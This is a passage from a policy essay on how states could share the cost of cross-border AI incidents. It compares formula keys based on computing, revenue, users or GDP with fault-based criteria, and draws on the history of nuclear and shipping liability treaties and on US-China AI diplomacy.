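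The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies this test to reporting and counts indirect causes. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the system's error counts as a cause. The guidance excludes harm from users' own unexpected mistakes. That makes sense for reporting, but in a compensation scheme a patient's claim would depend on whether the doctor's trust in the system's reading was an ordinary reaction or an unexpected mistake.

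Better records would help. Ordinary computer logs may not show what an AI agent did or why, according to a report by the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM described in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026). Investigators also need the prompts, the model's responses and a list of the tools it used. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI has asked the state to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models. That requirement could also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

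Foreign victims might still not see the records. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Officials may pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A treaty would have to require countries to share them. Without such a treaty, a tribunal could presume a defect, as the EU's new product rules let courts do. The Law Commission of England and Wales proposed a similar presumption in October 2026 for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

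Slow tracing matters much less under a formula, because governments can pay their shares as soon as they accept that an AI system caused the loss. The exception is a formula that charges the state of origin first, as the nuclear treaties do, because nobody can charge that state until they know where the agent came from.

### Putting a figure on the loss

Under either method, governments have to add up the damage. For physical property, the Commission's draft guidance suggests that harm is serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose, and that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. That threshold would be €50 for a €1,000 laptop and €10 million for a €200 million power station. It is unclear how the rule would apply to a hospital's records, which have no purchase price.

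Gomez and colleagues ran into a related problem with scales that rank harm from one to five. The Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots each reached level three in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine harm across categories, so neither case reached level four. Losses measured in money can at least be added across categories. But countries value distress or a lost day's trading very differently, so an agreement would have to specify which losses count and whose prices to use.

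### Computing capacity, revenue, users or GDP

AI laws already use computing, revenue and user numbers to decide which companies or models they cover. To divide a loss between countries, governments would need these figures for each country.

**Computing capacity** is the closest equivalent to reactor capacity in the nuclear formulas. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), European law presumes that a model is highly capable if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would count in Europe but not in California. Chip makers know roughly what they have sold, and electricity companies know how much power a data centre uses. But only the operator knows how much of that power goes into frontier models, because the same data centre may also run other services, such as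 film streaming.

A developer can avoid a computing key by renting machines in a country that hasn't signed the agreement. The key would also charge the country that hosts the machines, even if a foreign company controls them. It would reward a government for having fewer data centres but not for inspecting them. Smaller models can also be dangerous. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that free models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A key based on frontier computing would give that risk no weight.

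Definitions of frontier computing also go out of date. From 2027, California requires its technology department to review the state's definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can check them. An international key would need a similar review, and each revision would change what countries owe.

**Revenue** is easier to check, because auditors and tax authorities already examine company accounts. New York replaced computing with revenue when it redefined which frontier developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Assigning revenue to countries is difficult, though. If an American company sells a subscription to a Brazilian bank through an Irish subsidiary, any of the three countries could be the place of sale. Counting by the customer's location gives companies less room to shift sales on paper,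 but they could still hide AI revenue by selling AI as part of an office software package.

Dividing losses by revenue also misses models that earn nothing. The model that entered the Medicare portal was an internal prototype, and developers give open-weight models away. Companies and their governments would therefore pay less for models kept in-house or released for free, even though free release makes an incident hardest to stop.

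The number of **users** in a country measures how much it benefits from AI, much as a bank's local assets measure how much a country benefits from a rescue. The EU already presumes that a model has a large market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union, as Kierans and colleagues explain. But the companies hold the figures, and nobody counts the people running downloaded copies. A dentist who uses a chatbot twice a week may count the same as a business running thousands of agents day and night. Companies could merge accounts to lower their totals, and a government that pays according to its users has little reason to object. Under this key, a country also pays more for adopting AI, even if its people use only well-tested products.

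**GDP** can be used without cooperation from AI companies. Statistical offices already publish it, and the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund base what members pay largely on national income or output. It can be distorted too, as when Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there. But no government would shrink its economy to reduce its share of a future AI loss, so basing shares on GDP would not reward any particular conduct.

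### One loss, five ways of dividing it

An invented case shows how much the choice of basis matters. A company in state A develops a model, and a company in state B adapts it to manage records for hospitals and ports. The system corrupts records in four countries and causes $12 billion in losses. The developer pays $2 billion and goes bankrupt, and the company in B has no money, so the states have to divide the remaining $10 billion.

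A tribunal finds that A's regulator ignored warnings about the model and that B's regulator never looked at the adapted version. It puts 80% of the supervisory fault on A and 20% on B. The other figures come from the year before the incident.

| State | Harm suffered | Frontier computing | GDP | Use of the model | Supervisory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
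| C | 30% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| D | 40% | 0% | 10% | 15% | 0% |

With no agreement, each state or its citizens bear the harm that happened there. The first formula below is the European nuclear key, with frontier computing in place of reactor capacity. It gives GDP a weight of 35% and computing a weight of 65%. A has 50% of the GDP and 70% of the computing, so its share is 63%. The second formula divides the bill by use of the model. The last two rows apply the same agreed criteria (fault, use and GDP) with different weights. If fault counts for half and the others for a quarter each, A's share is half of its 80% for fault, plus a quarter of its 40% for use and a quarter of its 50% for GDP, or 62.5%.

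| Method | A pays ($ billion) | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Formula: 35% GDP, 65% computing | 6.3 | 2.175 | 1.175 | 0.35 |
| Formula: use alone | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Criteria: fault 50%, use 25%, GDP 25% | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Criteria: fault 20%, use 40%, GDP 40% | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

The nuclear-style formula and the criteria that stress fault charge A almost the same amount, but only because A had the most computing and was also the most careless. If the model had worked as its developer promised, and C's regulator were entirely to blame because it had let hospitals switch off the safeguards, A would owe $2.25 billion and C $5.875 billion with half the weight on fault. Under the formula, A would still owe $6.3 billion.

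Changing the weights on the criteria lowers A's bill by $1.05 billion, from $6.25 billion to $5.2 billion. Choosing one formula over the other lowers it by $2.3 billion, from $6.3 billion to $4 billion. More than twice as much money depends on the choice of formula here, but governments settle that choice while drafting the agreement, and A can then estimate its share from the previous year's figures. Under criteria, governments argue over the weights again after every incident.

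If the agreement lists the factors without weights, as the European banking memorandum of 2008 did, a tribunal could put all the weight on fault and charge A $8 billion, or put it all on use and charge A $4 billion. That $4 billion range is wider than the gap between any two of the keys, since A would pay $7 billion based on computing alone and $5 billion based on GDP alone.

Disputes over the facts can matter as much as disputes over the rules. The next table starts from the 35/65 formula or from the criteria with half the weight on fault, and changes one thing at a time. The change in shares of computing assumes that a lower threshold, such as Europe's, would include more models from C and D and reduce A's share from 70% to 60%.

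| What changes | A pays at first ($ billion) | A pays afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: a lower threshold for frontier computing | 6.3 | 5.65 | 0.65 |
| Criteria: the tribunal blames A and B equally | 6.25 | 4.75 | 1.5 |
| Criteria: the tribunal cannot establish fault and drops it | 6.25 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| Formula: only repair costs count as loss | 6.3 | 3.15 | 3.15 |

If the tribunal disregards fault when it lacks evidence, A saves $1.75 billion by withholding its developer's logs. Withholding them would gain A nothing under the formula, but A would have an interest in how officials define frontier computing, and it could press for a higher or lower threshold long before any incident.

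The last row assumes that repairing the records cost $7 billion and that the other $5 billion was business lost while the hospitals and ports were down. If the agreement covers only repairs, $5 billion is left to divide after the developer pays its $2 billion, and A's bill halves, as it would under the criteria. A's bill therefore depends more on whether lost business counts than on which of the two formulas is used. The victims would bear the uncounted $5 billion, including $2 billion in D if those losses followed the same pattern as the rest of the harm.

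## Whether states would join, and pay when asked

The tables in the last section assume that state A pays its share. But on that incident alone, A would do better to stay out of the agreement, because without one it bears only $1 billion of the loss.

In practice state A would usually be the United States or China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The two countries produce roughly 26% and 17% of world GDP. Under a key that weights GDP at 35% and computing power at 65%, the United States would owe about 58% of every bill and China about 16%. If both stayed out and the other states' payments did not change, a $1 billion fund would shrink to about $265 million.

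### Thirty years of signatures

Governments have often agreed on liability treaties and then failed to join them. Sachs (2008), in *Beyond the Liability Wall*, counted more than a dozen on cross-border environmental damage and found that few had taken effect. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2001) found that more than half of the conventions it reviewed were not in force. The table covers the treaties closest to an AI agreement.

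| Treaty | Agreed | Took effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention (nuclear, Western Europe) | 1960 | 1968 | 8 years |
| Vienna Convention (nuclear, worldwide) | 1963 | 1977 | 14 years |
| Space Liability Convention | 1971 | 1972 | Under a year |
| Joint Protocol linking Paris and Vienna | 1988 | 1992 | 4 years |
| Lugano Convention (dangerous activities) | 1993 | No | No ratifications |
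| Hazardous and noxious substances at sea | 1996 | Due November 2027 | 31 years |
| Supplementary Compensation (nuclear) | 1997 | 2015 | 17½ years |
| Basel liability protocol (hazardous waste) | 1999 | No | 12 of the 20 members it needs |
| Bunker oil convention (ships' own fuel) | 2001 | 2008 | 8 years |
| Kiev protocol (industrial accidents on rivers) | 2003 | No | 1 of the 16 members it needs |

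The Basel protocol would make companies strictly liable for accidents while they ship hazardous waste abroad or dispose of it. The UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists 13 signatories, ten of them European, and only Colombia went on to ratify. The other 11 members, all in Africa or the Middle East, joined later without having signed. Most of these countries have more reason to fear receiving waste than to expect to pay for accidents with waste they send. No country has joined since 2019.

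The Kiev protocol followed an accident in January 2000, when cyanide from a Romanian gold mine killed fish far down the Tisza river in Hungary. The UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists 24 signatures and one ratification, from Hungary. An AI treaty that attracted members in the same way would include countries exposed to harm from AI built elsewhere, such as Australia, but not countries where much of it is built, such as the United States.

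A treaty that needs few ratifications will still not take effect if states do not want it. The Lugano Convention, which would have made operators of dangerous activities strictly liable for harm to people, property and the environment, needed only three ratifications. According to Verdragenbank's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage*, nine governments signed it and none ratified it.

Eleven governments explained their positions on the convention in UNECE's *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001). Britain objected that the convention did not clearly define dangerous activities, dangerous substances or operators, and did not exclude trivial damage. Norwegian insurers had said that the compulsory cover would be hard to buy. Sweden disliked a 30-year limit for bringing claims because it already had a compulsory insurance scheme for old damage.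 Austria, Greece, Norway and Spain were waiting to see what the European Union would do, and the EU wrote its own law instead.

Each of these objections could come up again over AI. Governments have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident, insurers sell little cover, and European governments could decide to wait for EU rules. Spain also said it could not ratify the Lugano Convention because the convention covered accidents within a single country as well as across borders. Switzerland said this would require it to rewrite much of its domestic law, though Austria and Sweden did not object. An AI treaty limited to cross-border losses would avoid that dispute.

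### What the successful treaties had in common

Two shipping treaties show that a fund is the part of a scheme that takes longest to agree. The bunker oil convention makes shipowners strictly liable for spills of their own fuel and requires owners of larger ships to insure, but it has no fund. Governments adopted it in March 2001, and it took effect in November 2008 (i-law, *International Convention on Civil Liability for Bunker Oil Pollution Damage, 2001*). The convention on hazardous and noxious substances requires the same kind of insurance and adds a fund, which the companies that receive the cargo pay into after an accident.

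That fund caused most of the delay. Besides the trouble with reporting cargoes, governments could not work out how to calculate and collect levies on liquefied natural gas, as Mondaq's *Malta And The HNS Convention* explains. They amended the treaty in 2010 to fix this, but it took another 16 years to meet the conditions for starting it, which were 12 members that together received at least 40 million tonnes of the relevant cargo in a year. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden brought the membership to 12 when they joined in April 2026. IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026) reports that the 12 countries received 49.5 million tonnes in 2025. The four newcomers accounted for 27.8 million of that, according to IMO's *HNS.2/Circ.17* (2026), a notice from the UN's shipping agency. The eight earlier members received only about 21.6 million tonnes, so the treaty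 could not have started without some of the larger importers.

The cargo threshold protects the first members from having to pay for an accident with too few others to share the cost. The worldwide nuclear treaty has a similar threshold of 400,000 megawatts, which was about 40% of the reactor capacity of all the countries that had nuclear power in 2014. An AI treaty that needed members with 40% of the world's AI computing power could not take effect without the United States, because all other countries together have about a quarter.

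Sachs gives three reasons for the failures. The first is conflicts of interest between rich and poor countries, which fits the Basel protocol. The second is high negotiating costs for a small expected return, which fits Kiev, since serious industrial accidents on cross-border rivers are rare and few governments expected to collect. The third is terms that governments found too burdensome, which fits Lugano.

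Most of the treaties that took effect cover a single trade whose operators could already buy insurance, and the countries whose companies pay get something in return. Shipowners get limited liability, and reactor suppliers get protection from lawsuits. Ten treaties can't prove much, and even the Vienna Convention, which had all these features, took 14 years to take effect. But if the pattern holds for AI, compulsory insurance for developers would be the easiest part of a scheme to agree on, and a fund between states the hardest.

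AI may also revive the conflict between rich and poor countries. Tanner and colleagues report that when the United Nations consulted before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore want access to computing power more than a promise of compensation.

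### The Paris and Vienna nuclear treaties

For 25 years the nuclear treaties also left out victims in countries that had joined a different treaty. Italy belonged to the Paris Convention and neighbouring Yugoslavia to the Vienna Convention. If an accident in Italy had contaminated farmland in Yugoslavia, the Paris Convention would not have entitled the Yugoslav farmers to compensation. Italian farmers would probably have been no better off after an accident at Yugoslavia's Krško plant.

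Governments connected the two systems only after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. They did so through the Joint Protocol, which dates from 1988 according to WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026), published by an industry body for nuclear transport. Under the protocol, an operator is liable under its own country's convention, but its liability extends to victims in countries that belong to the other convention. The Vienna Convention had 46 members by March 2024, according to IAEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (2024).

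Energy Jobline (2025) reports that the newer worldwide fund was meant to be open to members of both systems, but no country in the Paris system joined until Britain did.

AI governance has begun to divide in a similar way. By the summer of 2026, the American-led Pax Silica group, which works on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither group appears to have proposed compensation rules. If each later wrote its own, a hospital in one group's member country that lost its records because of a model from the other group could be as badly placed as the Yugoslav farmers. Negotiators could avoid this with little effort by writing the link into both sets of rules at the start, instead of adding it after a disaster.

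### What a state of origin gains and loses

Suppose American AI systems cause $900 million in losses abroad in an average year, and foreign systems cause $300 million in the United States. Suppose also that a treaty charges the state of origin a third of each loss. American taxpayers would pay $300 million and American victims would receive $100 million, so joining would cost the country a net $200 million a year. It would be worthwhile only if the country gained other benefits worth at least that much.

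Under a treaty like the nuclear ones, American developers could answer claims in one court, up to a known maximum, instead of facing lawsuits in every country where a model did damage. Their government would also have a predictable bill. Before Britain joined the worldwide nuclear fund, its Treasury approved the £6.6 million it might owe per accident as a contingent liability, meaning a possible debt that depends on a future event. A treasury could not approve a sum in this way if a tribunal had yet to decide the country's share.

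The value of this protection depends on what a state would owe without a treaty. The American government probably owes Australia nothing for the Medicare breach, so immunity from such claims is worth little to it now. It would be worth more if courts accepted that developers are responsible for whatever their agents do, or if a second serious incident followed a warning that officials had ignored. A government that expects its legal position to worsen has a reason to accept a capped bill early.

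The obvious reason for a state to refuse is that its taxpayers would be paying foreigners for risks that private companies took. A government can meet this objection by billing the industry, as Congress tried to do with nuclear suppliers, but that rule is still not in force. Legislators who remember it may doubt that the government would recover its money.

A formula is easier for such a government to accept, partly because it can pay under one without admitting fault. Under agreed criteria, the state of origin could have to defend its regulators before a tribunal, and if the tribunal found them careless, lawyers could quote that finding in other cases.

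The British accession also suggests that governments dislike binding tribunals, even when a formula leaves them few sums to dispute. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero told Parliament that Britain would declare itself not bound by the nuclear treaty's dispute settlement procedures, as several other members had done, so that it could choose a procedure case by case. If governments refuse binding settlement there, they are unlikely to accept a tribunal that could move billions of dollars according to its view of fault.

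### Collecting from a government

A state that joins may still not pay when asked. No government appears to have called on either nuclear fund, so nobody knows how promptly members would send the money. The United States has often paid its United Nations dues late, even though members have a legal duty to pay them.

Members can leave the worldwide nuclear treaty by giving a year's notice. That stops a government from escaping the bill for an accident that has already happened. But under the same rule for AI, a country whose AI industry was growing fast could leave while its expected bill was rising. A longer notice period would help, though it might deter some countries from joining.

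A formula at least makes a refusal to pay visible. If a country owes $40 million and sends nothing, its finance ministry cannot plausibly say that the sum is unclear. If a tribunal applies criteria instead, a government can say for years that it accepts the treaty but rejects the tribunal's reading of the facts. Under either method, the other members could withhold payouts to public authorities in a country that is behind on its payments, as the oil funds already can when a state fails to send its reports.

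### The American and Chinese positions

China has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors but belongs to none of the nuclear liability treaties. In 2007 its cabinet set its own limits: an operator would owe up to 300 million yuan for an accident, and the state could add up to 800 million. The United States helped start the worldwide nuclear fund but has stayed out of the oil funds, preferring its own law on spills. China, but not the United States, has joined the bunker oil convention. The Space Liability Convention is the only treaty in the table above that both have joined.

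That convention makes each launching state liable without limit for damage on the ground, which is much harsher than any nuclear treaty. But when it took effect, a satellite from either superpower could have fallen on the other, and any launching country still has to expect that it could either bring a claim or face one. The United States is not in that position with Australia, whose AI companies are unlikely to cause much damage in America. It may be in that position with China, because American developers and companies use Chinese open-weight models, and an American agent could get into a Chinese network as easily as one got into the Medicare portal. The two governments therefore have more reason to bargain with each other than either has to bargain with everyone else.

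So far the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. At their Washington summit in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet working by mid-November and that warnings still depended on senior officials contacting each other directly. (The American government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Public statements did not set out who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

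Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two sides to agree on thresholds for notification and little more. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for notification. He says both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. American federal policy on frontier models is voluntary, and reports under California's law go to state officials.

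The published accounts describe no rules on compensation, shares or fault, and no way for victims to get access to a developer's records. The channel also does not cover third countries, so it would not have alerted Australia to the Medicare breach even if it had been running in June 2026.

A warning channel could conflict with a scheme based on fault. A dated alert is evidence of when a government knew of a problem, and the duty the International Court of Justice set out in the Albanian mines case depends on what the state knew. Officials may delay sending an alert if they expect a tribunal to read it. Agreed criteria could offset this by reducing what a country pays if it warns others early, as the Nordic and Baltic countries planned. Under a formula, the alert would not affect what each country pays.

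The November summit in Shenzhen did not go much further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A compensation treaty need not regulate anything, since it could let developers build what they like and charge them for the damage, but it is unclear whether his administration would agree.

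### A coalition of affected states

Countries that expect to be victims could set up a pool without the state of origin. Suppose eight countries of equal size each have a 10% chance a year of an AI incident that costs them $1 billion nobody else will pay for. Alone, a country would pay the full $1 billion about once a decade on average. In a pool, it would pay $125 million after an incident in any of the eight. Its average cost is $100 million a year either way, but the pool makes the payments smaller and more regular.

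This works for separate intrusions like the one in Australia, but not if a single faulty model damages all eight countries on the same day, because each would then pay $1 billion into the pool and take $1 billion out.

Members could agree on a formula quite easily. Most of them would have done nothing to cause the incident, so a tribunal would have little fault to weigh except a victim's own carelessness, such as leaving credentials exposed. A formula based on GDP would do. The pool could also take over the victims' claims and pursue the developer with one team of lawyers. It would need to take effect with only a few members, or it could end up like the Basel protocol, which is still eight members short of taking effect after 27 years.

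The existing coalitions have a different purpose. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Australia, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. As VOA describes it, the declaration covers the theft and smuggling of technology and the protection of ports, energy and computer networks, but not who pays when such infrastructure is damaged. Several of the partners depend on American chips and protection, so they may hesitate to form a group whose main purpose is to bill American companies.

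### Payment as a condition of market access

A coalition with a large market has more leverage because its members could require every frontier developer that sells there to pay into a fund or carry insurance, whether or not the developer's home country had joined. Shipping already works like this. Under the hazardous cargo convention, members must ensure that ships entering their ports have insurance, wherever they are registered. The IMO estimates that about 65,000 ships will need certificates, even though the convention had only 13 members by the end of June 2026, not including the United States or China.

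The sums need not be large. If a developer earns $10 billion a year in the member countries, a levy of 0.2% costs it $20 million, and it would lose far more by leaving. The condition can also apply to what all of the company's systems do, including models it never sells, such as the prototype that entered the Medicare portal. Companies that sell nothing in the member countries would still escape.

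The main danger is retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A single country of Canada's size probably could not hold out for long over an AI levy either, whereas the European Union or a broad coalition might. World trade rules generally require members to treat service companies from different countries alike, so barring a developer because its government had not signed could break those rules. Asking every developer for the same proof of payment is safer.

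If states make market access conditional on payment, a formula has to set the amount. An official can check whether a company has paid 0.2% of its sales or holds a valid certificate, but not whether it has paid a share that a tribunal has yet to set. After an incident, the tribunal could still use criteria to decide how much the fund recovers from the company at fault.

A condition of this kind applies only to companies, so their governments still owe nothing. But once a country's developers are paying into a foreign fund, its government could be more willing to join, because joining would give it a vote on how the fund spends the money.

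### Enforcing judgments in other countries

Countries could instead agree to enforce each other's court judgments against developers, without creating a fund. Members of the hazardous cargo convention must enforce each other's judgments on claims under it. Belgium, Germany and Sweden declared when they joined that they would apply European Union rules to each other's judgments.

This route suits criteria better than a formula. Courts already weigh fault and cause, and American courts can recognise foreign judgments for damages. A levy would be harder to enforce, because courts in many countries traditionally refuse to collect another country's taxes, and California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes taxes and fines. Australia could therefore hope to enforce a damages award against a developer in San Francisco, but not a levy of 0.2% of its sales.

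The 2019 Hague Convention is too narrow for AI, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, under which more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards. Arbitration binds only parties that have consented to it, but a country could require firms to consent before selling AI services there. The clinic in Melbourne could then take its claim to arbitration, and a court in California or Shanghai could enforce the award if it accepted that the dispute was commercial.

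None of this would settle how much one state owes another. Courts generally refuse to hear claims against a foreign government over its acts as a government, so Australia could not sue the United States in Sydney for failing to supervise OpenAI. To bring such a claim, Australia would still need a treaty that the American government had agreed to.
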